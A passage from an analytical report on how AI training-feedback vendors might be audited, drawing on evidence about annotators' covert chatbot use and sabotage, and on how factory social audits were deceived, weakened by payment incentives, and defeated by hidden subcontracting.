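Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting such use, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt of the article in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

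Detection methods have changed since Bulba Experts, when Scale told supervisors to use ZeroGPT. The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers, who check other contractors' work, to use any AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a suspected contractor what raised suspicion, since that would help the contractor hide AI use next time.

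Secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves a wrongly accused annotator with little to rebut. In contractors' Slack channels, people post examples and ask whether they are AI-generated. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor told Cox. Nobody in the article had checked these verdicts against what the annotators did, so the share of false accusations is unknown.

Most of these clues also depend on written text, so they can help with a critique or an example answer. But if an annotator pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks the one it recommends, the only clue left is how long the task took, and the annotator can wait before clicking.

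Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. They said they either paid no attention and chose at random or "purposely" chose the worst output. They doubted that it mattered much, because hundreds of other people were rating answers. Cox doesn't tie the sabotage to OpenAI in particular, and the admission is the only evidence for it.

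Simple arithmetic mostly supports the saboteur's doubts. In the business-plan example, 75% of careful annotators preferred the honest answer. One saboteur among 300 annotators, always reversing their own choice, would lower that share to 74.8%. In a team of ten specialists, one saboteur would lower it to 70%, the same as if two of the ten clicked at random. A saboteur does twice the damage of a random clicker because reversing every choice cuts an annotator's chance of picking the honest answer from 75% to 25%, while clicking at random cuts it to 50%. Small expert projects are therefore more vulnerable to sabotage than large general ones, and vendors now recruit heavily for expert work.

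### The vendor's own figures

A buyer that can't watch the work may judge a vendor by its workforce instead. *Metrics Manipulation* (Sharma, 2026), an article in the outsourcing trade press, reports that corporate buyers have for years chosen suppliers partly by their staff turnover and their ratings on Glassdoor, where employees review their employers. Suppliers report their own turnover figures and can influence their ratings.

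The lawsuit that prompted the article concerned TaskUs. Bloomberg Government's *TaskUs, Investors Get Final Approval for $18 Million Settlement* (2025) describes the company as a provider of customer support and content moderation, so the case comes from a neighboring industry. Investors sued in 2022, alleging that TaskUs had misled them from its 2021 share offerings until January 2022 by praising its low turnover and leading Glassdoor rating. According to BFA (2025), the law firm that represented them, turnover was high, and the company required new hires to post reviews during training, before they had experienced the job.

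Every one of those reviews could have been sincere, since the alleged deception was in when the company collected them. BFA's *All Ongoing Litigation & Results* explains that the court let claims about both the rating and the turnover proceed. A labeling vendor could make its inter-annotator agreement look just as good by measuring it only in annotators' first week, when they are rested and know they are on trial. An auditor who recalculated the figure from the same records would find it correct.

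TaskUs settled for $17.5 million, and a judge approved the settlement on December 4, 2025. No court found that the company had done anything wrong. TaskUs' *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, states that the defendants deny all the allegations, settled only to avoid further litigation, and expect insurance to fund the payment. On the investors' side, BFA's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval* (2025) concedes that there was "no assurance" that the court or a jury would find the statements false or misleading.

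An unproven allegation by investors, who weren't TaskUs's customers, doesn't justify treating all such figures from vendors as "unusable", as a technology consultant quoted by Sharma concludes buyers now should. The case is better evidence of how much work it can take to check a vendor's account of itself. BFA spent nearly three years on the suit, obtained more than 540,000 pages of documents, and took part in 13 depositions of witnesses to the facts, who had to answer under oath. It still couldn't be sure of proving its case about two workforce figures. A factory's social audit, by comparison, takes a few days and can't compel anyone to testify.

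Labeling vendors also advertise the size of their workforce, which may mean little. Arends and Cleary, in a 2025 investigation for the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, counted more than 5,770 job advertisements that the platform Mindrift posted in four months under only 238 different titles. In July, Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members in its online community, yet workers described waiting weeks or months for a task. Mindrift replied that it needs a large pool because contributors typically work only a few hours a week. On its website, it assures clients that it has already found and vetted suitable experts.

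That is a reasonable way to meet sudden demand. But Adio Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the reporters that annotators' own cooperatives fail to attract clients because their pools are so small. If buyers choose by headcount, they are rewarding vendors for size, which doesn't indicate who will do the work or how recently that person practiced. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for other platforms in Kenya, estimated that perhaps 10 out of 100 stayed after a largely unpaid first month. At that rate, beginners could produce much of a vendor's output even if its membership kept growing.

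### How common is it?

Researchers have measured AI use in other kinds of online work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up later that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated a rate of around 30% on a summarizing task. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

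Those estimates are out of date, since the models have improved a great deal and many more people use them. The somewhat newer *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, reports that about 34% of survey participants recruited on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. People may hide such use, so the true rate could be higher.

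None of these rates can be applied directly to annotators at Mercor or Scale. All three studies concern writing, whereas an annotator in a hurry can pick one of two answers faster than a chatbot can compare them. Vendors also forbid AI use and dismiss people for it. But a $280 programming task like those on Marlin offers far more reason to cheat than a short summary does. No comparable measurement for annotators at a large labeling vendor seems to have been published.

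Even a rate well below 30% could matter, because a small biased group can reverse a close comparison. For example, annotators doing their own work might prefer the less flattering of two answers by 55 to 45. If 15% of them quietly passed the comparison to the same chatbot, and it consistently favored the more flattering answer, that answer would win.

We can't infer from dismissals how many workers used AI. A vendor that removes 100 people for using it may have caught nearly all of those who did or only one in ten, and a vendor that removes nobody may not be checking. Some of the people removed may also be innocent. A Nigerian worker told Arends and Cleary that Mindrift had blocked her account for breaking a rule, without telling her which one, and had kept about $140 she had earned. Journalists' sources aren't a random sample of annotators either, since people with a grievance or a good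 story are more likely to talk.

Even less is known about how much bad feedback got into a trained model. The vendor may reject a bad item, the developer may discard the batch after testing it, and whatever remains may have little effect on training. Good performance by the final model would not prove that the feedback was sound either, because a modest share of wrong labels barely lowered accuracy in Wu's experiment. Measuring this for Bulba Experts would require Scale's records of what it rejected and delivered, an expert review of a sample of the delivered items, and Google's records of which delivered items it used.

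## Why did factory audits miss so many violations?

In 2012, auditors certified that the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met the labor standard SA8000. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that these conditions clearly violated SA8000.

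A locked exit should be among the easiest violations to find, because an auditor only has to try the door. At Ali Enterprises, someone may have unlocked the exits for the visit, the auditors may have run out of time, or they may have noticed the locks and left them out of the report. Auditors and workers have described all three failures at other factories.

### How a factory deceives an auditor

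Hiding violations from an auditor is called audit deception. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) collects accounts of it from workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, interviewed the workers away from work and without their employers' knowledge. It didn't ask everyone the same questions about audits, so the interviews are better evidence of how deception works than of how common it is.

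A factory that wants to hide long hours can keep one set of time records for itself and another for auditors. After Transparentem's investigation, buyers' auditors found two sets at an Indian manufacturer, which said the second was a safeguard against errors in its attendance system. At another site in India, nearly all the workers interviewed were one to four years younger than their medical proof-of-age certificates stated. That company denied trying to mislead auditors. A labeling vendor could keep double records more easily than a factory, because its time logs and review scores are database entries that it can edit before anyone outside sees them.

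Some factories hide underage workers on the day of an audit. A girl in India, who was 14 according to her identity card, said managers locked young workers in a room until the auditors left. In Myanmar, some underage workers who lived too far away to go home waited under container trucks parked in the street. A labeling vendor wouldn't need to hide people who work from home on borrowed accounts, because a visiting auditor wouldn't see them, and the vendor may not know about them either.

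Managers coach the workers who stay. One worker in Myanmar said the factory handed out written answers to auditors' questions and hid the sheets before the audit. Others there said workers were paid two to six times the daily minimum wage for answering well. A vendor could coach annotators just as easily by posting a message in the project's chat channel the evening before an audit.

Deception can also make a buyer's safeguard produce false evidence. The owner of two Malaysian factories wanted proof that migrant workers hadn't paid for their jobs, so it requested videotaped interviews before they left home. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers Transparentem interviewed at the factories said recruiters had forced them to lie on camera. One had already paid about $2,100 and would have lost the money and the job by refusing. A recorded denial is more convincing to an auditor than no evidence.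 A vendor could produce similarly misleading evidence by refusing to pay annotators until they declare that they didn't use a chatbot.

Another Malaysian factory gave workers keys to the lockers that held their passports, but several workers said the lockers were in a guarded room they couldn't freely enter. The manufacturer denied this. A local organization hired by one of its buyers found no deception and reported that some workers preferred to keep their passports themselves. Transparentem then interviewed several workers again, and they still said they couldn't get their passports freely. An outsider can't be certain who was right, and an auditor on a short visit would have been in a worse position to judge.

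Workers may also have reasons to lie. A migrant worker in Malaysia explained what would happen if the factory failed its audit: "If we don't have orders, it's over for us". Annotators could likewise lose their income if a developer stopped using their vendor. Annotators may also have more to hide than factory workers. Someone working unpaid overtime is the victim of the violation and could gain from telling the truth, but an annotator who clicked at random or used a chatbot is responsible for the misconduct and is often the only witness to it.

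### How often are the records false?

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45% rested on "unreliable" or "falsified" information. Transparentem cites this figure without explaining how Kuruvilla judged an audit unreliable. If auditors flagged the bad records, the 45% leaves out any deception they missed. If "unreliable" also covers missing time cards, some of these factories were disorganized rather than dishonest. The figure is strong evidence that auditors often work from records they can't trust, but it shouldn't be read as a rate of fraud.

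Two smaller figures support this. The Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body that includes clothing brands, reported that 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010 presented fake wage records. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, 40% said they had met workers who seemed coached. Coaching is a common tactic, so this share is lower than one might expect, perhaps because good coaching is hard to notice.

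A labeling vendor's files could be just as unreliable, but nobody seems to have published enough audits of vendors to estimate how many are.

### Who pays, and who visits

The auditor also affects how many violations a report lists. Short and colleagues studied this with records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which shared them on condition of anonymity. The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70% of the audits took place in China, and clothing was the largest identified industry.

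Every factory in the data had at least two audits, so the study could compare different audits of the same factory instead of good factories with bad ones. It counted violations of rules that auditors apply the same way everywhere, including rules on child labor, wages, working hours and safety. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

Short and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to estimate how each feature of an audit changed the expected number of violations, holding constant other features such as the year, the number of auditors and how many audits the factory had already had. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid (the coefficient was −0.084, which multiplies the expected count by exp(−0.084), or 0.92).

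| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations | Change per average audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or agent paid, not the buyer | −8% | −0.55 |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | −4% | −0.28 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +6% | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | +7% | +0.43 |
| One more training course | +2% | +0.14 |
| Unannounced, not announced | +3% (could be chance) | +0.19 |

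Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation. The predicted count also rose with experience, from 6.1 for teams whose longest-serving member had two years at the company to 6.7 for those whose member had six, then leveled off. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

The effects of payment and of having women on the team held up in every subset of audits tested. But the effects of returning auditors and of training became too small to distinguish from chance when the analysis excluded either audits by a single person or each factory's first audit.

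The reasons are less clear. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers are mostly women and talk more openly to other women. A returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. The companies also didn't choose at random who paid for each audit, so something else about those audits could explain part of the 8%. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, avoided that problem by assigning auditors at random.

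Even together, these effects are modest. If they multiply, an all-male team with a returning auditor, paid by the supplier, would report about 18% fewer violations than a new, mixed-gender team paid by the buyer, or a little over one fewer violation in an average audit. If a labeling vendor paid its own auditor and kept inviting the same one back, the evidence suggests that the report would be somewhat too favorable.

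But the study can only compare what auditors reported, so it can't detect violations that no auditor finds. Suppose a factory has 20 violations and hides 13 of them so well that nobody finds them. Auditors report the other seven when the buyer pays for the audit, and about 6.4 when the supplier pays. The study would detect the difference of 0.6 but not the 13 hidden violations.

The same limitation makes it hard to tell whether audits improved the factories. Reports averaged 9.1 violations at a factory's first audit in the data and 4.4 from the sixth onward. Managers may have fixed about half the problems or learned what auditors look for. A feedback vendor's scores could improve between audits for either reason.

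Figures published by the auditing company ELEVATE suggest how much audits can miss. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) quotes ELEVATE's comparison of its audits with its phone survey of workers. In Bangladesh, 30% of surveyed workers said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, while ELEVATE found inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.18% of its audits. The figures for India were 28% and 0.8%.

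These percentages measure different things, since one is a share of workers and the other a share of audits, and many workers may witness the same incident. If anything, this difference makes the audits look worse, because even in a factory with 500 workers, one serious case is enough for an audit to report. Harassment leaves little trace in a company's files. Asking a chatbot which answer to choose also leaves little trace, so an audit of a labeling vendor could miss most annotators who do it.

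### Too little time

Human Rights Watch also interviewed 20 current or former auditors, most with more than ten years' experience, and 23 people from suppliers and brands. Nearly all of them spoke under pseudonyms. They weren't a random sample, but they agreed on many of the problems, starting with time.

Auditing companies measure time in auditor-days, so two people who spend two days at a factory use four. SMETA, one of the most common audit formats, allows one auditor-day for the smallest factories and five for those with more than 2,000 workers. In that time the team has to cover wages, hours, safety and much else. A former brand representative said that on a visit of a day or two, an auditor was "only going to see what the management brings to you".

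Low fees help explain the short visits. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 study of a supplier to 70 brands, whose audits cost between $645 and $3,700 each. The brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases. Brent W., an auditing expert, asked why a supplier would choose a company that takes three days when a cheaper one offers to finish in half a day. He contrasted these visits with a recent investigation of one Asian manufacturer, which took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said such investigations are rare and usually follow a front-page story or the threat of an import ban.

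Transparentem describes two audits of the same site, with 1,500 to 2,000 workers, that illustrate how extra time can help auditors find violations. One company's auditors and a representative of a local organization interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problem. Even if five interviewers had worked without a break, they would have had about nine minutes per worker. Another group of companies hired a consultancy that interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days. Its individual interviews averaged 30 minutes, and it found several major problems. The teams differed in more than time, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a buyer with only the first report wouldn't have known about those problems.

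Auditors also find it hard to follow up on what they hear. Bima B., an auditor in Indonesia, heard that managers were ending the contracts of pregnant workers. The women had left the factory and he couldn't confirm the allegation during his visit, so it wasn't included in his findings. Interviews outside the factory might have helped, but in a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10% reported that their audits included such interviews.

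An audit of a labeling vendor could also be too short, and checking the feedback would take longer than checking a payroll. At about an hour per comparison, one engineer could repeat only about 16 of the Marlin project's coding tasks in two working days.

### Findings that disappear

Auditors sometimes find violations that are left out of the final report, in some cases because the client doesn't want to see them. Than T., who audited a factory in Myanmar for a Japanese brand, told Human Rights Watch that she submitted more than 20 findings and got the report back with nine. Her supervisor said the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor discovered that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email and leave it out of the report. A brand had paid for that audit too, so having the buyer pay doesn't remove the pressure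 to leave out violations.

Clients can also punish an auditing company for an honest report by hiring a competitor. Bima B. once failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage, and the brand switched to another auditing company. He estimated that his employer faced this kind of retaliation in about 20% of his cases. The owner of another auditing company said that suppliers who want a "flexible" auditor hint that they might order 50 or 100 more audits. Some auditing companies charge little for the audit and then sell the factory advice on fixing the problems they found. A labeling vendor could likewise shop around for a lenient auditor, and a developer in a hurry for data might also prefer not to hear about problems.

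The best-documented example is V.K. Garment, a factory in Thailand that made clothes for the British supermarket chain Tesco. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025) compares several accounts that the auditing company Intertek gave of one visit. Intertek's annual audits from 2017 to 2019 found no serious violations. Workers later said that managers had coached them and made them sign false payroll records. In July 2020, some workers told the auditors the truth and showed them their real payslips.

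Intertek wrote two reports on that visit. The one for Tesco compared workers' payslips with the company's records and found that two workers had received 54% and 45% less than the records showed. It gave the factory two out of six points for transparency and noted suspected coaching. The other was a SMETA report, which suppliers can share with their customers. It stated that no worker earned less than the minimum wage, attributed the inconsistencies to poor record-keeping, and described the managers as cooperative.

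Managers then demanded to know who had talked to the auditors. Within a month, the factory had locked out 134 workers who refused to sign new job applications. When workers complained to Thailand's labor department, Intertek sent it the reports in English with short summaries in Thai. The summaries named one of the workers who had complained, although the auditors had promised confidentiality, and didn't mention the suspected coaching. The department relied on the summaries when it rejected the claims for unpaid wages, but it awarded the workers some severance pay.

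Canning concludes that Intertek was protecting its client. She writes for Partners for Dignity and Rights, a workers' rights campaign group, and includes little from the auditing companies' side. The format may account for part of the contrast, since at least one figure in the SMETA report was attributed to management. That would explain why the report included the managers' account, but not why it omitted the workers'. In 2022, 130 former workers sued Tesco and Intertek for negligence in England, and the case was ongoing when Canning's report came out in June 2025. A vendor that sells to several AI developers could likewise arrange for them to receive different accounts of the same audit.

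Canning's other two cases concern what a signature proves. In 2020, workers at Hulu Garment in Cambodia put their thumbprints on a sheet with a payslip attached, believing they were confirming their wages. The text underneath said they were resigning, which would cost them their severance pay. More than 300 protested the next day. Amazon, one of the factory's customers, hired the consultancy Impactt, which found that the workers had been unable to give informed consent but still presented resignation as one of two options available to them.

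At Hong Seng Knitting in Thailand, a supplier to Nike, managers had workers sign forms "requesting" unpaid leave. Nike hired ELEVATE to investigate and, based on its report, called the leave "consensual and voluntary". Thailand's labor department had ruled in one worker's case that signing the form only acknowledged receiving the information. Vendors of AI training feedback can collect thousands of similar confirmations with a click, such as confirmations that annotators have read the guidelines, and these prove even less than signed forms.

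Errors like these are more likely to go uncorrected because few people see the reports. An audit report usually belongs to whoever paid for it, and the workers it describes rarely get to read it. With SMETA, the supplier decides which customers can see the report and can withdraw their access. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that publishing reports would make everyone in the industry, including the auditor's own company, work more carefully. Labeling vendors could keep their audits just as secret, and annotators would be even less able to correct mistakes in them, since many don't know which developer they are working for.

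### What the audit industry answers

Auditing companies accept some of this criticism. In 2019, ELEVATE acknowledged that social audits are not designed to detect forced labor, harassment and similarly sensitive abuses. Impactt has said that standard audits interview too few workers to detect illegal recruitment fees. On this view, clients are wrong to expect a routine audit to find what an investigation would, and they have to pay for more if they want it. Brent W. said that auditing companies have little influence over the method because the market already has a standard product.

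The industry can also point out that audits find an average of 6.5 violations per visit, and that without them many buyers would know almost nothing about their suppliers. Even Transparentem calls audits "a crucial tool". Auditors also can't force anyone to act on a report. Than T. met someone from a brand a year after auditing one of its factories and realized that the brand hadn't read her findings.

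The record of Top Glove, a Malaysian maker of rubber gloves, offers evidence both for and against factory audits. The Guardian reported in 2018 that 28 social audits in two years had not stopped the company from withholding workers' passports, an allegation the company denied. In January 2021 Impactt, which Top Glove had hired, said that conditions did not amount to systemic forced labor. Two months later, American customs officials found that the company was using forced labor. But Impactt kept working with Top Glove on a program that included payments to workers, and when the officials lifted their import ban that September, they credited it with a positive role.

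The industry's defense is reasonable for abuses that are hard to see. It is weaker when a company sells routine audits as evidence that those abuses are absent, as Canning accuses ELEVATE of doing. Tesco also cited its "robust auditing process" in response to the V.K. Garment allegations. The defense doesn't explain why auditors missed the locked fire exits at Ali Enterprises, which a routine audit is meant to find.

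Auditors of labeling vendors could make the same defense with more justification, since much of what matters about feedback is hard to see. They would also often have no building to inspect. When annotators work from home, a remote inspection may be the only practical kind, but the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors, the auditing industry's professional body, doesn't regard a remote inspection as a full social audit.

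## How do low prices and hidden subcontracting defeat audits?

Even a thorough, honest audit of a factory does little for a buyer if the factory sends the order somewhere else. In November 2012, more than 100 workers died in a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory near Dhaka, Bangladesh. Clothes for a large American retailer were in the building, although the order had gone to a different, authorized factory. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed the next spring and killed more than 1,100 people, other brands similarly said they had placed no orders with the factories there.

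### Where the orders went

Unauthorized subcontracting is hard to measure because suppliers have good reason to hide it. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) provides a rare measurement, using the records of a company in Asia that matches clothing brands with factories and supervises production. The records covered 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The factories sent 36.4% of these orders to sites not on the company's authorized list, without informing the buyer.

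The factories in these data were unusually candid about subcontracting because they had nothing to lose by telling the truth. The middleman's employees already visited every order during production to check that the clothes met the specifications, so a factory that had passed an order on had to tell them where to go. After Rana Plaza, one division of the middleman began recording the answers, without telling the suppliers or penalizing anyone. Separate building inspections, which other people carried out perhaps once a year, put factories on the authorized list.

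Of the 226 factories, 128 never used an unauthorized site, 26 always did, and 72 did for some orders. In *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), an article for managers, the same researchers report that industry insiders call the constant offenders "mock factories", which pass the buyer's audit and then produce nothing. A buyer can drop a mock factory once it knows about it, but the 72 occasional offenders handled more orders than the mock factories and accounted for about four fifths of the unauthorized subcontracting.

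Caro and colleagues estimated how each feature of an order affected whether a factory subcontracted it, holding the factory's usual habits constant.

| Feature of the order | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the 36% average |
|---|---|---|
| The factory subcontracted its previous order | +31 | +87% |
| The price was 25% below the factory's usual price | +3.3 | +9% |
| The factory had 30 more days to deliver | +2.7 | +7% |
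| The buyer was a well-known brand | −8 | −22% |

The previous order matters most, probably because of capacity. A factory with more work than it can handle this week is likely to have too much next week too. Some of the effect may simply come from similarity between consecutive orders. If two are for the same shirt in different colors, a factory would naturally send both to the same place.

A 25% price cut raises the chance of hidden subcontracting only from about 36% to 40%, a smaller effect than most accounts of the industry would suggest. But the study compared each price with what the same factory usually got for that kind of garment. If a factory's prices are always low, the analysis attributes any resulting subcontracting to the factory rather than to price. The 9% estimate therefore describes the effect of an unusually cheap order and may understate the effect of years of low prices.

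Factories subcontracted 24% of rush orders, compared with 38% of orders with more than two months to deliver. Caro and colleagues suggest that urgent orders tend to be for fashionable clothes that small informal workshops can't make, whereas almost any workshop can sew a plain T-shirt.

They also tested whether a buyer could have predicted which orders would be subcontracted. A simple model trained on earlier orders correctly predicted the outcome of more than 82% of later ones. The model needed each factory's past record to do this. With only order details such as price, size and deadline, it was right 51% to 66% of the time, not much better than always guessing that the factory would do the work itself. When the model was also given the outcome of the factory's previous order, it was right at least 92% of the time.

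These figures partly support brands that claim ignorance of hidden subcontracting. The middleman could have predicted most cases, but only because it had asked factories about the practice in good faith and recorded their replies. A brand with only its own order book would have missed most cases. If the middleman had started punishing factories for admitting the practice, it would probably have stopped getting honest replies.

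The data don't identify the subcontractors or describe conditions there, and some may have been decent. Caro and colleagues write that many unauthorized factories in China are safer than the average workshop in Bangladesh but can't manage the paperwork to get on the approved list. The study doesn't cover the quality of the clothes. Almost all the orders came from North American buyers, mostly lesser-known brands, and the eight months began soon after Rana Plaza, when suppliers had reason to follow the rules. Factories in Bangladesh reported subcontracting only 0.15% of their orders, compared with 48% in China. That may reflect the scrutiny after the disaster, or factories there may have been less willing to tell the visitors the truth.

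A labeling vendor is in the position of a full factory when a developer suddenly wants thousands of comparisons from chemists. If the vendor can't recruit enough chemists, it may pass the work to another company. Annotators who rent out their accounts also pass work to others, on a smaller scale. A developer could copy the middleman's method by asking vendors where each batch was done and promising not to penalize them for the answer. The developer would at least learn which vendors need watching.

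### When cheating pays

Suppose a supplier can save $100,000 by using a cheap, unauthorized workshop. If the buyer finds out, the supplier loses a contract worth $1 million in future profit. The buyer audits half its suppliers, and an audit detects the cheating 40% of the time, so the chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The supplier's expected loss is $200,000, twice what it would save, so it doesn't use the workshop.

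This assumes that the buyer really would end the contract. In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) found that failing grades improved a factory's later compliance only when the buyer threatened to end the contract.

Now suppose the supplier can spend $20,000 on false production records and coaching for its workers, which cuts an audit's chance of detecting cheating from 40% to 10%. The overall chance of detection falls to 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, and the expected loss falls to $50,000. With the $20,000 spent on hiding it, cheating costs $70,000 and saves $100,000, so the supplier gains $30,000.

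A price cut can have the same result even if the supplier hides nothing. If the buyer bargains the supplier's profit down from $1 million to $400,000, a 20% chance of losing the contract costs the supplier an expected $80,000 instead of $200,000. The auditors are as good as before, but the risk of losing the contract is no longer enough to deter cheating.

Auditing every supplier would make cheating unprofitable if the supplier still spent the same $20,000 on hiding it. On a $1 million contract, a certain audit with a 10% chance of detection costs the supplier an expected $100,000, so it goes back to being honest. But it may be able to hide its cheating better. Suppose it could spend $60,000 on a more elaborate deception that cuts each audit's chance of detection to 3%. The table shows its options.

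| Suppliers audited | Spending on hiding | Chance the buyer finds out | Expected loss | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $0 | 20% | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Half | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Half | $60,000 | 1.5% | $15,000 | +$25,000 |
| All | $0 | 40% | $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| All | $20,000 | 10% | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| All | $60,000 | 3% | $30,000 | +$10,000 |

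When the buyer goes from auditing half its suppliers to auditing all of them, a supplier's best choice changes from the cheap deception to the elaborate one. The buyer pays for twice as many audits, but the supplier triples its spending on hiding, and the chance of detection falls from 5% to 3%.

Plambeck and Taylor, in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, worked out when this happens in general. In their model, a supplier divides its effort between care, which makes a violation less likely, and hiding, which makes an auditor less likely to notice one. More auditing gives the supplier a reason to do more of both, but the two are substitutes, because a supplier that hides well gains less from avoiding violations. In the example, when the buyer audited half its suppliers, the supplier's expected loss from cheating was $50,000, so avoiding a violation was worth that much to it. After the buyer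 doubled the audits, avoiding a violation was worth only $30,000, so a supplier that could adjust its level of care would take less.

Whether more auditing backfires depends on how fast the cost of hiding rises. If each improvement in the deception costs much more than the last, the supplier can't hide much more, so extra audits lead it to take more care. If further hiding is cheap, extra audits lead it to take less care. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* also gives a simpler test. More auditing backfires if the supplier is already likely to fool the auditor, so buyers with ineffective audits should be the most reluctant to order more. Publishing bad audit results, lending the supplier money and even penalizing it for deceiving an auditor can backfire under the same condition.

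The model also implies that when auditing backfires, paying a supplier less makes it take more care, which seems to contradict the price-cut example. Suppose again that the buyer audits everyone, but the contract is now worth $400,000. The elaborate deception is no longer worth the money, so the supplier goes back to the $20,000 version. The chance of detection rises from 3% to 10%, and the expected loss from cheating rises from $30,000 to $40,000. This supplier would still cheat, but one that could adjust its level of care would have a somewhat stronger reason to be careful.

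A price cut gives a supplier less reason to keep the contract, whether by honest work or by lying. Whether it weakens honesty or lying more depends on how much the supplier is hiding. In the data from Caro and colleagues, lower prices went with more subcontracting, which fits the ordinary view, but they note that the factories faced no penalty and so had no need to hide anything.

Plambeck and Taylor's evidence that the backfiring condition is common in practice is anecdotal, though some of it is suggestive. Nike, which had one of the most closely watched audit programs in the world, wrote in its 2012 sustainability report that monitoring often "only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems" (quoted in Supply Chain Digest, 2017). A Newswise summary of Taylor's research mentions software that can produce two sets of reports, which makes deception easy to expand.

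Labeling vendors can probably hide subcontracting more easily than factories can. A garment maker that wants to conceal a second workshop has to account for fabric, trucks and people. A vendor's records are easier to alter, and a chatbot can write a plausible explanation for every judgment at almost no cost. If developers only ordered more document checks, vendors with something to hide could falsify their documents more convincingly.

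### What buyers pay, and when they order

Buyers are partly responsible for low prices and overfull factories. Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro's *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains* reports on a 2016 survey of suppliers by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. In the year before the survey, 39% of suppliers had accepted orders at prices below the cost of production. In textiles and clothing, the share was 52%.

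Of the suppliers that had sold at a loss, 77% said they wanted to secure future orders, and interviews suggested that loss-making orders were a minority of their business, so selling at a loss isn't necessarily a sign of desperation. But these suppliers still had to save money somewhere. Suppliers whose buyers imposed prices below cost outsourced 16% more of their production than others. The average supplier outsourced 12%, so if the 16% is a relative increase, the share would rise to about 14%. This effect of price is also modest, and the survey didn't ask whether the buyer had approved the outsourcing.

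Buyers rarely help pay for the standards they impose. More than 90% of suppliers had to follow a buyer's code of conduct, but only 17% of those shared the cost of audits with a buyer, and 9% received financial help. Suppliers said that, on average, a quarter of their customers were willing to pay more when the minimum wage in the supplier's country rose.

Only 1,454 of the 41,387 suppliers that got the questionnaire (3.5%) answered it. Those with complaints about their customers may have been more likely to reply, so 39% is not a reliable estimate for suppliers in general.

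Anner (2019), in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains*, used a better way of finding respondents in Bangladesh, starting from a random sample of factories on a government list and having a team visit them. The 223 factories surveyed reported that the average price of a garment fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, while the time they had to deliver an order fell from 93 days to 86. In the same period, the government raised the minimum wage by 77%, and 87% of the factories said their buyers hadn't raised prices in response.

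The factories' average profit margin in 2016 was 7.7%, or about 36 cents on a $4.64 garment. The price had fallen by 39 cents in five years. Another fall of that size would eliminate the margin unless the factories reduced their costs.

Anner argues that these pressures push factories toward unauthorized workshops. Orders arrive unevenly, and suppliers fear that refusing one will leave them idle later, so they accept more than they can make. One supplier told the survey team, "We do subcontract orders. We need regular orders." The survey didn't measure how often this happened, so the link between these pressures and subcontracting rests on Anner's argument and comments like that one. Harvard Business School's *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze* summarizes Anner's later study of Indian clothing suppliers, which found that price pressure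 and shorter deadlines in 2017 and 2018 led them to send more work to unregistered factories.

These findings seem to conflict with the low rate of subcontracting for rush orders in the middleman's records. A short deadline on one order and a general shortage of time may have different effects. A factory might keep an urgent order in-house because the customer is watching it, and subcontract a routine one to make room. The rush order would then cause the subcontracting, but it would be recorded under the routine order. This explanation is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

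### Pay and deadlines for annotators

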